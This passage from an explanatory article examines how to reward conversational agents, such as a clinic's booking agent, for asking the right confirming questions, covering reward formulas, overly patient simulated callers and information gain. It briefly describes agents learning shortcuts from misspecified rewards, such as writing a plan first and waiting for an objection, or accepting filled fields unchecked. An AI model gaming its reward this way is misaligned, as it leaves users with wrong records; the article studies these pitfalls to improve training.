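Ma and colleagues also scored how little the agents demanded of the user, based on the number of questions and the sensitivity of the details they drew out. That score improved in six comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in two. In the software-repair example, it fell from 0.089 to 0.076 while task success rose. The method accepted edits based on task success alone, so it did not penalize questions that helped only a little.

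For a clinic, the main advantage of written instructions is that staff can read them. A manager could spot and reject an edit that stopped the agent from asking about allergies. If training caused the same change in a model, staff could find it only by testing the model.

Agents that asked in text completed more tasks in 9 of 14 comparisons, while agents that used forms respected the users' preferences best in 10 of 14. All the users were language models, so the results don't show whether a person would notice a wrong value more easily in a form.

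### A reward for confirming the right things

None of these three methods rewards an agent for spending its questions where errors cost most. A reward that did so could take this form:

R = S − Σ L<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> − pn

S is the value of completing the task, L<sub>i</sub> is the loss from a mistake in field i, w<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the field ends up wrong and 0 otherwise, p is the penalty for each question, and n is the number of questions. If the training calls resemble real ones, an agent that maximises this reward will follow the cost rule and ask whenever a question prevents a loss greater than p. The reward fails when the calls or the values chosen for S, L<sub>i</sub> and p are unrealistic.

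An agent trained with a simulated caller who is too patient learns to ask about many phone numbers that aren't worth a question. Suppose the simulated caller listens to every read-back, corrects every error and never hangs up. The repair rate in training is then 100%, instead of 35% with real callers. At £0.30 per question, asking about a phone number becomes worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 1.5%, but with real callers the threshold is 4.3%. If one in 100 real callers also hangs up at each question and a lost booking costs £30, the average cost of a question rises to £0.60.

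An agent has little reason to ask questions if the caller supplies every detail unprompted. Tang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks in which the operator stated all the hidden facts in the first message. The model asked fewer than one question per ten tasks, and at most two of its 24 first plans were unworkable, compared with 14 to 16 when it had to ask for the facts. An agent trained only with such callers would have no reason to learn to ask.

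A caller who corrects mistakes afterwards has a similar effect. In Ask2Decide, GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6 questions per task, but its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. A reward based on the final plan would have credited the model for that improvement. At the clinic, an agent trained on such a reward would learn to write first and wait for an objection, even though none would come.

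People are less helpful than the usual simulated user. Tang and colleagues recorded 19 participants playing the operator and compared them with a language model given a simple prompt. After a wrong plan, the participants left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the model. They often said only that the plan was wrong. The participants had the facts in front of them and were following the study's rules, so distracted customers might leave out even more.

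Suppose a developer sets a flat penalty of £10 for an error in any field. With the error rates from the clinic example, a question about the marketing preference seems to prevent £0.35 of loss, one about the phone number £0.175, and one about the allergy £0.07. If each question costs £0.30, the agent learns to ask only about the marketing preference.

Even when the losses are correct, training can remove the differences in their size. The formula used for MUA-RL divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. If seven of eight attempts earn the same reward and the eighth earns less, the eighth gets about −2.6 whether it missed an allergy, a loss of £2,000, or asked one extra question, a loss of £0.30. Calls with an extra question are far more common than calls with a missed allergy, so the model would mostly learn to ask fewer questions. A developer who trains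 with losses in pounds should leave out the division or make sure that attempts at the same call differ in the errors that matter.

A fixed penalty per question also doesn't account for confirmation fatigue. The simplest fix is to make the simulated caller less attentive after each question, so that needless questions lower the reward by making the caller more likely to miss a later error.

Other recent work tries to value asking or exploring more directly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses information gain to teach models to clarify, while *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) deals with the cost of exploration. Basic information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, regardless of the stakes. At the clinic's error rates, finding out whether an entry is right yields 0.47 bits of information for the marketing preference, 0.29 for the phone number and 0.14 for the allergy.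 The clinic should ask about them in the reverse order. Tang and colleagues cite a study of the game Battleship in which asking more informative questions didn't improve play on its own.

### Unclear requests and uncertain values

Most of this work trains or tests agents on requests that leave something out. Zhang, Knox and Choi dealt with ambiguous questions, Tang and colleagues hid facts from the agent, and Ma and colleagues removed details from task descriptions. Missing information matters in such tasks. When Ma and colleagues gave four models the full description of a software problem, the models scored 2.3 to 10.6 times as high as they had by asking in text.

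An uncertain extracted value is harder to notice than a missing one. If Petrie doesn't give a phone number, the agent can see the blank, but if it mishears "thirteenth" as "thirtieth", nothing seems to be missing. Training on vague requests could teach an agent to ask about blank fields and accept filled ones without checking.

MUA-RL comes closer, since the agent loses its reward if it writes a wrong value to the database. But the simulated customers typed their details, so the agent never had to consider whether it had misheard them. It could still misread the details, such as when a customer mentioned two orders, and the reward would have discouraged those errors.

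None of these experiments trained an agent to decide when to confirm a value it might have misheard or misread. Narrower systems learned parts of this skill. Bohus and Rudnicky's model learned to interpret callers' replies, and Parashar and colleagues' program learned to ask about doubtful words. But Parashar and colleagues' program treats every word as equally important, so an error in a drug name counts no more than one in a greeting.

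A direct experiment could start from calls like those in τ-Elicitation, where the researchers know every correct value. It would add a loss for each field, a penalty for each question, and simulated callers who behave more like people. Tang and colleagues' simulated operator shows one way to build such a caller. Their software first chooses a reaction, such as rejecting a plan without explaining why, at rates measured in the human sessions. A language model then writes the reply. The simulated operator left out the fact needed for the correction 48% of the time, compared with 43% for the human participants.

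For the clinic's agent, the most important rate is how often patients say yes when the agent reads back a wrong birthday or a list of allergies with one missing. Ordinary call recordings contain few such cases. Researchers could collect more by asking volunteers to phone a test line that sometimes reads back a wrong value and is not connected to their real records.
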